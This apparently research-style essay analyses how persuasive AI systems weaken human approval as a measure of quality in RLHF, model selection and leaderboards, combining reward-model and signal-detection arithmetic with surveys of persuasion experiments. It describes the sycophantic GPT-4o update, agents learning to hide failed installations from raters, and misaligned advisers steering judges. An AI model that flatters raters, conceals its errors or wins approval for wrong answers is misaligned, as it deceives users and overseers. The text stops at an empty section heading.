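# What human approval still reveals about quality when AI systems are persuasive

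## Where human approval is used in AI, and why persuasion threatens it

Developers use human approval to train AI systems, choose between versions of them and rank them against competitors. Approval here means any favourable judgement of an output, such as a high rating, a thumbs-up, a choice of one answer over another, or a decision to accept finished work. All three uses depend on good outputs getting approval more often than bad ones. Persuasion threatens this because AI systems have become very skilled at it, and a skilled persuader can win agreement for a weak case.

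Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks whether daily ibuprofen is safe. A rater (a person whose approvals a developer records in order to train, select or rank AI systems) compares two answers. The first, in three plain sentences, warns that ibuprofen can make the blood-pressure drug less effective and strain the kidneys, and advises asking a pharmacist. The second runs to four paragraphs. It gives dosage figures, explains how the two drugs act on different systems in the body, and raises the worry about kidneys but dismisses it. The second answer is wrong, but the rater has no medical training and only a few minutes, and she picks it because it seems carefully thought out. The developer's data then counts the wrong answer as the better one.

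### From an approval to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses choices like hers to change an AI system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard procedure to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

The developer starts with a language model that already answers questions in a conversational format. It samples two or more answers to the same prompt and asks a rater which she prefers. Raters compare answers because people are inconsistent when they give absolute scores, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Some interfaces also let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this, but the training data kept only which answer the rater preferred.

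Human choices are too slow and costly to collect for every output in a training run, so the developer fits a reward model: a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The usual formula, which appears in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), turns two such numbers into a predicted human choice:

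P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it so that its predictions match raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If six raters in ten prefer the wrong answer about ibuprofen, the best-fitting scores put that answer ahead by the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.4 points. Lambert makes the milder point that the winning answer in preference data is often incorrect and only better than the alternative. This does no harm when the winner is less wrong, but it becomes a problem when the winner is only better argued.

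In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point, but a small preference among raters can still become a large one in the finished system. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(score gap / penalty weight). With a gap of 0.4 in favor of the wrong answer and a weight of 0.1, the odds shift by a factor of more than fifty. A system that began by giving the right and wrong answers equally often would end up giving the wrong one about 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the right one. Real training runs move toward this optimum but don't reach it.

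Developers then repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the updated model's answers and refitting the reward model. Lambert reports that comparisons are most useful when they come from the current family of models. Each round therefore shows raters a more skilful version of whatever style of answer they preferred in the previous one.

All this rests on the intuition, which Lambert spells out, that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That is surely right for a limerick, but it is much less obvious for the ibuprofen question. Persuasion is a threat only in cases like the ibuprofen question, where good answers are hard to recognize.

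### Where approval enters in 2026, and where machines have replaced it

Developers still use paid comparisons to train frontier models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its training methods, and describes crowd workers who do "preference selection". The model's training data also includes conversations from users who agreed to share them. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) again lists preference data for reinforcement learning for the later Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 is vaguer, and mentions information that users and human trainers provide.

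AI products also collect approval from their users. A user who clicks a thumbs-up is grading the answer to their own question, often without knowing whether it is right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this can go wrong. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Before launch, OpenAI had tested it with a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, but began withdrawing it within days and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

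So approval misled OpenAI in the decision to launch, and probably in training too. The company's diagnosis of the training problem was tentative. It blamed several changes in combination, and it still considers the clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The episode also involved flattery more than argument, since users liked hearing that they were right and did not have to be talked into a false conclusion. It is good evidence that approval can diverge from quality, but weaker evidence that persuasion causes the divergence.

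Public leaderboards depend on the same kind of judgement. On the best-known one, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or for a tie.

Human approval is now also used to review the work of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as rewriting part of a program. A person accepts the work or sends it back, and the output they approve may be thousands of lines long. Anthropic admits in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that was testing it. The company did not consider this a significant risk with that model, but it warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The warning comes from people who were accepting such work themselves, but they did not present it as a measurement of how often this happens.

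Developers have replaced human raters with programs wherever a program can check the output. Lambert describes how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has spread since late 2024. In this method, the training signal for a mathematics problem is whether the answer is correct, not a rater's opinion of it. Programs can also check whether a response follows some kinds of instructions, such as a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g.

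For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use AI graders. These are language models that compare two answers using written principles, or score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Low cost is a large part of their appeal. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. Automatic measures can also fail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* thanks two researchers in its acknowledgements for noticing that an automatic score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, had overstated the model's gains.

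Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. Persuasion would undermine this rule by biasing human judgements too. Raters' random mistakes cancel out as the data grows, but if a persuasive argument for a wrong answer sways most raters the same way, more data only reinforces the reward model's error.

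Dividing the work between people and AI graders makes this worse. Some of the research Lambert reviews gets its best results by sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to AI graders. Human approval is therefore used mostly where no program can settle the question, and on those questions raters have the least knowledge of their own for checking a confident argument.

### Attitudes, beliefs and approvals

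Persuasion means changing what people think or do by communicating with them. It includes both honest argument and manipulation, and studies of it may measure quite different things.

An attitude is a stance for or against something, such as a tax or a change in immigration policy. Reasonable people with the same facts can hold opposite attitudes, so a shift in attitude is rarely right or wrong in itself. A factual belief, such as the belief that ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril, is true or false, so a change of mind makes a person more or less accurate. Approval is a judgement of the output, so a reader can admire an essay but reject its thesis, or believe everything in an answer but rate it low for being rude.

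Most of the recent evidence is about AI's effects on attitudes, but developers collect approvals, and inferring effects on approval from effects on attitudes requires separate evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated. There is no obvious reason to expect effects on approval to track effects on attitudes more closely.

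### How a persuasion experiment works

The first three of the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follow the usual design. Participants rate their agreement with a policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns some to talk to a persuader, human or AI, who argues for the stance. The rest, the control group, chat with an AI system about a non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rates the same stance again.

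Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, in temperament and education as well as politics, so a systematic difference between them afterwards comes from the conversation. Ratings also change without any argument, because people answer a question differently the second time or become more agreeable after a pleasant exchange. The group given the control chat shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

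Suppose average agreement rises from 45 to 58 among people who met a persuader, and from 45 to 47 in the control group. The persuasive effect is then 13 minus 2, or 11 percentage points (pp) on the rating scale. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so an effect of 11 pp does not mean that 11% of people changed sides. In practice, researchers compute the effect with a statistical model that also adjusts for each person's starting attitude and for the issue.

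Dropouts can distort the comparison if people who found a persuader irritating leave before the second rating. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched participants left without giving a final answer, and the dropout rate differed between conditions in two of the four studies. AI's advantage over human persuaders remained when the researchers recalculated it under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people.

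A design like this measures very well whether a persuader can shift people's opinions. But the researchers choose the stance in advance and count movement towards it as success, whatever its merits. To learn how much an approval reveals about quality, researchers need outputs whose quality they already know, so that they can compare how often people approve the good ones with how often they approve the bad ones. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

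### The worry and the opposite possibility

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast on X that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the full post. The forecast of superhuman persuasion has arguably come true in text conversation, since Hackenburg and colleagues found AI systems more persuasive than expert humans.

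If AI systems' persuasive skill develops faster than their general competence, there will be a period in which they are better at winning raters over than at being right, and training on approval will reward them for it. This can happen without anyone intending it. According to the summary of *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Altman worries more about accidental AI persuasion than about intentional takeover. RLHF is one plausible source of accidental persuasion, because it trains models to give answers that people prefer, and these include persuasive ones.

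Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the persuaders' claims and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share that was inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. A rater who feels that she has learned a lot will probably approve. But raters may be harder to fool than these participants, who had come to have a conversation rather than to judge.

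An equally serious possibility is that persuasive answers often persuade because they are right. An adviser defending a true claim can cite real evidence and answer follow-up questions without inventing anything, and doesn't have to hope that the listener is unaware of a fact that disproves it. On this view the invented rater was unlucky, and the correct answer about ibuprofen might well have won if it had been given the same four paragraphs and the same care. Greater persuasive skill would then make approval more informative, provided that it helped good answers more than bad ones.

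In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the volume of information it supplies, and they point out that such persuasion could leave citizens better informed. That depends on whether the information is accurate, which varied widely between AI systems. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The same rater's approval could therefore be good evidence of quality for one system's answers and poor evidence for another's.

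## Theory: how to measure what an approval reveals

Suppose a system writes 200 answers, half of them good, and raters approve 90 of the 100 good ones. If they also approve 30 of the bad ones, then 90 of the 120 approved answers are good, or 75%. If the system gets better at defending its bad answers, so that raters approve 60 of them, the share of approved answers that are good falls to 60%. If raters approve 90 of the bad answers, it falls to 50%, which is the same as the share of good answers among all 200, so approval no longer helps to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

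### Likelihood ratios and bits

The share of bad outputs that raters approve is the false approval rate. Bayes' rule turns the likelihood ratio (the approval rate of good outputs over that of bad ones) into a probability:

odds that an approved output is good = odds before the approval × likelihood ratio

With a false approval rate of 30%, the ratio is 3, so approval raises even odds that an answer is good to 3 to 1. The starting odds matter as much as the rater does. If only one answer in ten is good, the same rater's approval raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, so three in four approved answers are still bad. At a ratio of 1, approval doesn't change the odds. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral.

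The likelihood ratio of approvals ignores what a developer learns from rejections. Mutual information counts both. It is the average amount by which a verdict reduces uncertainty about quality, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability p, then

information = H(overall approval rate) − average of H(approval rate) over good and bad outputs

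In the first case, raters approve 60% of all answers, and H(0.6) is 0.97. H(0.9) is 0.47 and H(0.3) is 0.88, which average 0.68. The difference between H(0.6) and this average is about 0.30 bits, compared with one bit from a perfect judge.

| False approval rate | Likelihood ratio | Approved outputs that are good | Rejected outputs that are bad | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 87.5% | 0.30 bits |
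| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 80% | 0.09 bits |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Doubling the false approval rate from 30% to 60% removes more than two thirds of the information about quality. Most of the remaining information comes from rejections, because 80% of rejected answers are still bad. This is consistent with OpenAI's continued trust in thumbs-down ratings.

### Discrimination and bias

A rater may approve more bad outputs because she can no longer tell them from good ones, or because she has started saying yes to everything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. In its simplest form, each output gives the rater an impression of how good it is, and she approves any output whose impression passes her threshold. Her impressions of good and bad outputs form two overlapping bell curves, with a higher average for the good ones. Her discrimination, written d′, is the distance between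 the two averages in standard deviations, and her bias is where she sets the threshold.

To calculate d′, we convert a rater's approval rates for good and bad outputs into positions on the bell curve, then subtract the second from the first. If she approves 90% of good outputs (1.28 standard deviations above the middle) and 30% of bad ones (0.52 below it), her d′ is 1.81. If only the bad outputs become more persuasive and she approves 60% of them, her d′ falls to 1.03.

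Suppose instead that every output, good or bad, becomes more convincing by the same amount. When the false approval rate reaches 60%, she also approves 98% of good outputs, and d′ is still 1.81. Her approval of a single output is about as weak a sign of quality as in the other case, since 62% of what she approves is good. But if she sees a good and a bad output side by side, she'll pick the good one 90% of the time, compared with 77% for the rater whose discrimination fell. Comparisons have this advantage over thumbs-up buttons because they don't involve an approval threshold, so a general readiness to say yes doesn't affect them.

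The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one rater is better than another for every purpose exactly when randomly scrambling the better rater's verdicts could reproduce the worse rater's. Suppose a rater approves 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. Randomly turning 5% of her approvals into rejections and 45% of her rejections into approvals gives the verdicts of a rater who approves 90% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones. So persuasion that raises approval only for bad outputs makes approval worse for any use a developer might have for it.

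Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of raters unranked, though. Scrambling the verdicts of a rater who approves 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones can't reproduce those of a lenient rater who approves 98% and 60%, and the reverse is also impossible. The lenient rater's approvals are weaker evidence that an output is good, but her rejections are stronger evidence that it is bad, because 95% of what she rejects is bad. A developer who discards an output only when at least 90% sure that it is bad would get no use out of the stricter rater, whose rejections don't provide that much certainty, even though her verdicts carry more information overall (0.30 bits against 0.19). Bits are a good general measure, but the rater who provides more of them isn't always the better one for a given job.

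### Persuasiveness as one ingredient of approval

Outputs are rarely just good or bad, and persuasiveness varies from one to the next. A simple model allows for both:

approval = quality + persuasiveness + noise

Approval is now a score, such as how strongly the rater likes an answer. Quality and noise each have a variance of 1. Noise covers haste, mood and everything else that has nothing to do with the output. Persuasiveness is whatever the output's wording adds to or takes from the score beyond what its quality earns. If persuasiveness has a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with quality, then

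correlation of approval with quality = (1 + ρs) / √(2 + s² + 2ρs)

| Standard deviation of persuasiveness (s) | Its correlation with quality (ρ) | Correlation of approval with quality | How often the better of two outputs wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.71 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 63% |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 62% |

(The last column assumes that all three ingredients follow bell curves.)

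Approval tracks quality less well when the outputs a rater compares vary in persuasiveness. The average level of persuasiveness does not appear in the formula. If all of a system's answers were equally persuasive, approval would track their quality equally well however persuasive they were. In a pairwise comparison, the choice depends on the difference between two scores, so adding five points to both changes nothing.

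Comparing two outputs fully cancels the effect of persuasiveness on approval only when both are equally persuasive. When a developer tests a new model against an old one, or a leaderboard ranks rival models, the outputs may differ a great deal in persuasiveness, and the more persuasive system gains an advantage in every comparison. Nothing cancels the effect in a thumbs-up on a single answer either, because there is no second answer to compare it with.

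How much approval reveals also depends on whether persuasiveness tracks quality. Good answers may be easier to argue for. If the correlation between persuasiveness and quality is +0.5 and s is 1, approval is slightly more informative than it would be with no persuasiveness at all. Persuasiveness helps only when this correlation exceeds about 0.37 if s is 1, or 0.5 if s is 2. Below that, the variation it adds outweighs the quality it reflects. A negative correlation reduces what approval reveals by more than an equally strong positive correlation increases it. When s is 2 and the correlation is −0.5, approval has no correlation with quality.

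We can't determine the sign of that correlation by algebra. Hackenburg and colleagues found wide differences in accuracy between persuasive AI systems, which suggests that the sign may vary from system to system.

In the model, adding raters also helps little when an answer persuades all of them equally. Averaging the scores of a very large number of raters raises the correlation between approval and quality from 0.71 to 1 without persuasiveness, but only from 0.41 to 0.45 when s is 2.

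### Picking the most approved output

Rather than take a random approved output, developers usually sample many and keep the one with the highest score, or train the system until high-scoring outputs become common. Selecting for high scores favours whatever raises them, including features unrelated to quality.

In the model with independent persuasiveness and s at 2, the most approved of 100 outputs scores about 6.1 points above average, of which 1.0 comes from quality, 4.1 from persuasiveness and 1.0 from lucky noise. The more approved of two outputs scores 1.4 above average, of which 0.2 comes from quality. Picking from 100 outputs instead of two therefore produces a better one, but it also widens the gap between the winner's approval score and its quality from about 1.2 points to 5.1. Without persuasiveness, the winner of 100 would have had 1.8 points of quality.

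Auctions have the same problem. As Milgrom explains, a company bidding for oil rights is more likely to win when it has overestimated the oil than when it has underestimated it, so winning suggests that the tract holds less oil than the company estimated. Economists call this the winner's curse. Sensible bidders allow for it by bidding less, and they pay for better estimates. A reward model makes no such allowance unless a developer builds one in, and the training algorithm treats its highest scores as accurate.

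Two changes to the model make selection harmful or useless. If the negative correlation between persuasiveness and quality is strong enough, selecting from more outputs gives worse results. With s at 2 and a correlation of −0.75, the most approved of 100 outputs is 0.7 points below average in quality, while the most approved of two is only 0.2 below. Bell curves may also underestimate how persuasive the most persuasive outputs are. If a few outputs are far more persuasive than a bell curve allows, and persuasiveness is unrelated to quality, then the most approved output in a large enough set will be one of those few, and its quality will be about average.

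### How far a persuader can move a rational judge

So far the rater has simply been susceptible to persuasion. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even a perfectly rational rater who knows that someone is trying to win her approval can be led to approve far more often than she would if she had full information.

In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but he must report the full result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how he designed it. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation and convict 30% if it were perfect. The prosecutor's best design gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

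Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get an incriminating result. When the judge sees that result, she considers guilt and innocence equally likely. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when indifferent, though a slightly more accurate investigation would make her prefer to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The investigation gives her about 0.28 bits of information about guilt but doesn't make her verdicts more accurate.

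Bayes' rule limits how many convictions the prosecutor can get this way. The judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it, so every innocent person he makes look guilty weakens the evidence against the others who look guilty. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 50% likely, he can get at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of defendants convicted. If she requires 90%, he can get at most a third convicted. A demanding standard of approval therefore gives some protection.

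The yes-or-no verdict is also part of the problem, because it lets the prosecutor provide only as much real evidence as he needs for a conviction. If the judge instead announced a probability of guilt, and the prosecutor's reward rose in proportion to it, no investigation could raise his average reward. This is a reason to ask raters how confident they are, although the answers are hard to use because people give absolute scores inconsistently.

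Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, apply the same framework to a misaligned AI adviser. A person has to guess the answers to n yes-or-no questions, and the AI, which knows the answers, wants her to guess yes as often as possible. They prove that when the AI uses its best strategy, her expected number of correct guesses is at most halfway between what she'd get with no advice and a perfect score, which is never more than one and a half times the no-advice figure. She gains nothing if the questions are independent of each other, but when the answers are related, pushing her towards yes on one question can reveal something useful about another. The largest gain they construct is about 26% over what she'd get alone, in an example with six questions.

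RLHF can produce this kind of persuasion without anyone intending it. Training on approval favors whatever outputs get approved, and the best policy for getting approval may look a lot like the prosecutor's. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper on AI systems that promise to follow instructions about process and then don't, overgeneralizes when it describes RLHF as shaping a model's words into exactly this kind of optimal persuasive signal. When raters can check an answer, being correct is the surest way to get their approval.

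### Sceptical buyers

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses what evidence will exist. In an older line of theory, the evidence already exists and the persuader chooses how much of it to show. Rational receivers do much better in this case. In Milgrom's version, a salesman holds several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't lie, and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the buyer's decision.

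To see why, suppose a product comes in ten grades and every seller can prove the grade of his own. The seller of grade 10 proves it so that buyers don't mistake his product for a lower grade. Silence now means grade 9 at best, so the seller of grade 9 proves his grade too, and then the seller of grade 8. This continues until only the seller of the lowest grade has nothing to gain from disclosure. The sellers disclose because the buyer assumes that whatever they withhold is bad.

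The result fails under several conditions, most of which apply to raters. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, list three known obstacles: the buyer may not know whether the seller has any evidence, disclosure may be costly, and the buyer may be naive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models the first with a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one with no result, which makes the product look slightly better than it is. An AI agent benefits from the same doubt when it doesn't mention whether it ran the tests on its code.

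Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a fixed number of facts, fewer than the salesman has. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes that everything he left out is no better than the worst fact he reported, but she learns much less than she would from the full set. A rater with five minutes to review a program thousands of lines long is in a similar position, if she is as sceptical as the buyer about what she isn't shown.

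In Milgrom's model, the buyer chooses how much to buy, so the salesman gains from each improvement in her opinion. With a thumbs-up, an AI system gains nothing by proving that its answer is excellent rather than adequate, since both get the same click. Systems with the best answers then have no reason to distinguish themselves, so the chain of disclosure doesn't start. Ali and colleagues cite Titova and Zhang (2024) on when a persuader whose audience has a fixed set of responses can do as well by disclosing selectively as by designing the evidence from scratch. Comparisons should restore some of the pressure to disclose, because a system with the better answer gains by showing that it is better.

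Human raters fall short of these rational receivers in several ways. They usually don't know which system wrote an answer or what its training rewarded, and the system changes between rounds of comparisons. They know only roughly what share of its answers are good. Someone who has never heard of a drug interaction can't notice that an answer leaves it out. And unlike Milgrom's salesman, a language model can make false claims, and the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were bad at detecting them.

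In theory, a rational rater who approves only outputs that are probably good may approve too many, but her likelihood ratio can't fall below 1, and following her own judgement never leaves her worse off on average than ignoring the evidence. A real rater who overestimates how often confident answers are right loses this guarantee, and could be more likely to approve a bad output than a good one.

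### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops only one of the usual assumptions, that the rater sees everything the AI did. She is still competent and cares about the right things, but she sees only a log of the work. She forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers whichever log she thinks came from the better piece of work. If she saw everything, enough comparisons would reveal her values precisely enough to find the best behaviour. When she sees only the logs, standard RLHF learns to reward work that looks good to her.

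Their main example is an agent installing software. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points to the user, a failed one is worth −12, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. If attempts succeed half the time, trying is worth −1 on average, so the agent should do nothing. But suppose that when the rater sees no message, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing. She then values an empty log at −1.2. On average, she gives an agent that tries and hides its failures 4.4 points (half of 10 plus half of −1.2) and an agent that does nothing −1.2, so RLHF will teach the agent to hide its errors.

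Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system gets a better score by making the rater overestimate it more. They prove that training can go wrong here in only one other way, overjustification, in which the system does worse work to stop the rater from underestimating it. For example, an agent might clutter the log with detail the user doesn't want, because the rater would otherwise suspect it of having done nothing. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that she worked hard and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

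To prove the theorem, suppose B is the behaviour that is really best and L is the behaviour that looks best to the rater. If they differ, L looks better than B but is worse, so apparent quality minus true quality must be larger for L. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so on average the rater must overestimate L more than B, underestimate it less, or both. The theorem also assumes that the same events always produce the same log. When outputs are either right or wrong and the rater is sure of her verdicts, overestimates are false approvals and underestimates are false rejections. Training that raises the system's apparent success rate without making it right more often must therefore produce more false approvals, fewer false rejections, or both.

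A suspicious rater only partly solves the problem, because a rater who is too suspicious rewards overjustification. A rater who knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences would solve it fully. Lang and colleagues note that such a rater could give correct feedback without looking at the log, and they call the case unrealistic.

The paper also considers correcting for the rater's blind spots. If a developer knew exactly what the rater believes when she sees each log, the training algorithm could account for those beliefs. In four simulated tests with artificial raters, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, and the corrected version found it three times. Better software can't fix the fourth failure, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore show only how much she values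 the two cases on average. Someone who hates the suppression command and someone who doesn't mind it would give identical feedback, however much data was collected.

The model doesn't include persuasion in the ordinary sense, because the log depends only on what happened on the computer and the agent can't argue its case to the rater. Lang and colleagues mention a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the balance is growing, but they don't analyze this case. An AI system that summarizes its own work can influence what the rater believes about the parts she never sees.

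## Experiments on attitudes: AI against human persuaders

Most experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In early 2024, AI systems could write arguments about as persuasive as an ordinary person's, and two years later they were more persuasive than champion debaters in conversation. Their lead seems to come from making so many factual claims, and this source matters more than the size of the lead for what human approval reveals about quality.

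### From parity to a lead

For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic chose 28 subjects on which it expected few people to have settled views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and collected arguments of about 250 words on both sides. People competing for a bonus wrote some of these, and five Claude models wrote the rest. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument in favour of it, and rated their support again. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class. The human arguments were still slightly more persuasive, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, was small enough that it could have been chance.

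Its human rivals were not trained persuaders. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the same period, against people who were, in an experiment with 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages on polarized American issues were about as persuasive as the human experts' messages, and more persuasive on some issues.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) moved from single messages to live debates. They put 900 Americans into ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

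GPT-4 with personal data did best. Its opponents had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with the other side than participants in an ordinary debate between two humans. This means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without personal data, its lead over humans was not statistically significant, and having the data gave humans no measurable benefit. These results are all relative to debates between two humans. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to leave the debate more attached to the side they had just argued, so part of GPT-4's success was avoiding that effect.

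The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance alone, was 0.07 rather than 0.04, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Their best estimate is still that personal data raised the odds by 49%, but the uncertainty ranges from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. So the experiment shows that GPT-4 could beat ordinary people in a debate, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 did so by tailoring its arguments.

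### What makes a system more persuasive

A much larger study was able to separate these possible causes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political stances. The researchers varied the model's size, training, instructions and knowledge of the participant. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI persuader moved people by 9.4 pp.

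Participants who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved by 6.9 pp, and those who had a conversation with the same model moved 3.6 pp more. A rater who compares two finished answers is more like the reader of a message than like someone in a conversation, so the conversational results probably overstate how much a single answer can persuade her.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 pp. The trend was clear among open models that the researchers had tuned for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models it was too weak to detect, probably because each developer adds its own further training, which can matter more than size. For example, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two are equally large by outside estimates.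 Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with 100 times as much computation as the current best would add only 3.2 pp.

OpenAI's training methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell what made GPT-4o more persuasive. Training on approval is an obvious possible cause, since developers use it at this stage, but the experiment can't show whether it was responsible.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. First, they trained a small and a large version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. This had no significant effect. Second, they built a reward model by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted 12 replies (20 in a later experiment), and the participant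 saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the open models' persuasive effect by 2.3 pp, from a baseline of 7.3 pp, and made the small Llama about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

This method is closely related to RLHF, although the reward model predicted changes of opinion rather than approval, and it was used to choose among replies without retraining the model that wrote them. It still learned from ordinary people's responses what would persuade others, and using it to choose from a dozen drafts was enough to make the replies more persuasive. Anthropic tried something similar in 2024 by asking its models to judge how persuasive arguments were, but their scores didn't match human responses well. The reward model probably did better because it was trained on tens of thousands of recorded conversations.

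The same procedure added only about 0.6 percentage points on commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much. If so, the result fits the simple model in which approval is the sum of quality, persuasiveness and noise, since selection in that model can favour persuasiveness only to the extent that outputs differ in it.

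Instructions had an effect of similar size. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Storytelling and the other strategies from research on persuasion were less effective than facts. Among these, appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's own views, were also less effective than the bare instruction to persuade.

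Personalization, which has caused more public alarm than any of these, added 0.4 pp to a baseline of 8.5 pp. The team tried putting the participant's own explanation of their opinion into the model's instructions, training the model on personal data, and giving personal data to the reward model, but no method added more than 1 pp. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found no advantage in tailoring GPT-4's written messages to their readers. Salvi and colleagues' corrected estimate is larger but too imprecise to contradict these results.

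If personalizing an argument adds so little, the same arguments probably work on most people, and that is when extra raters help a developer least.

### The price in accuracy

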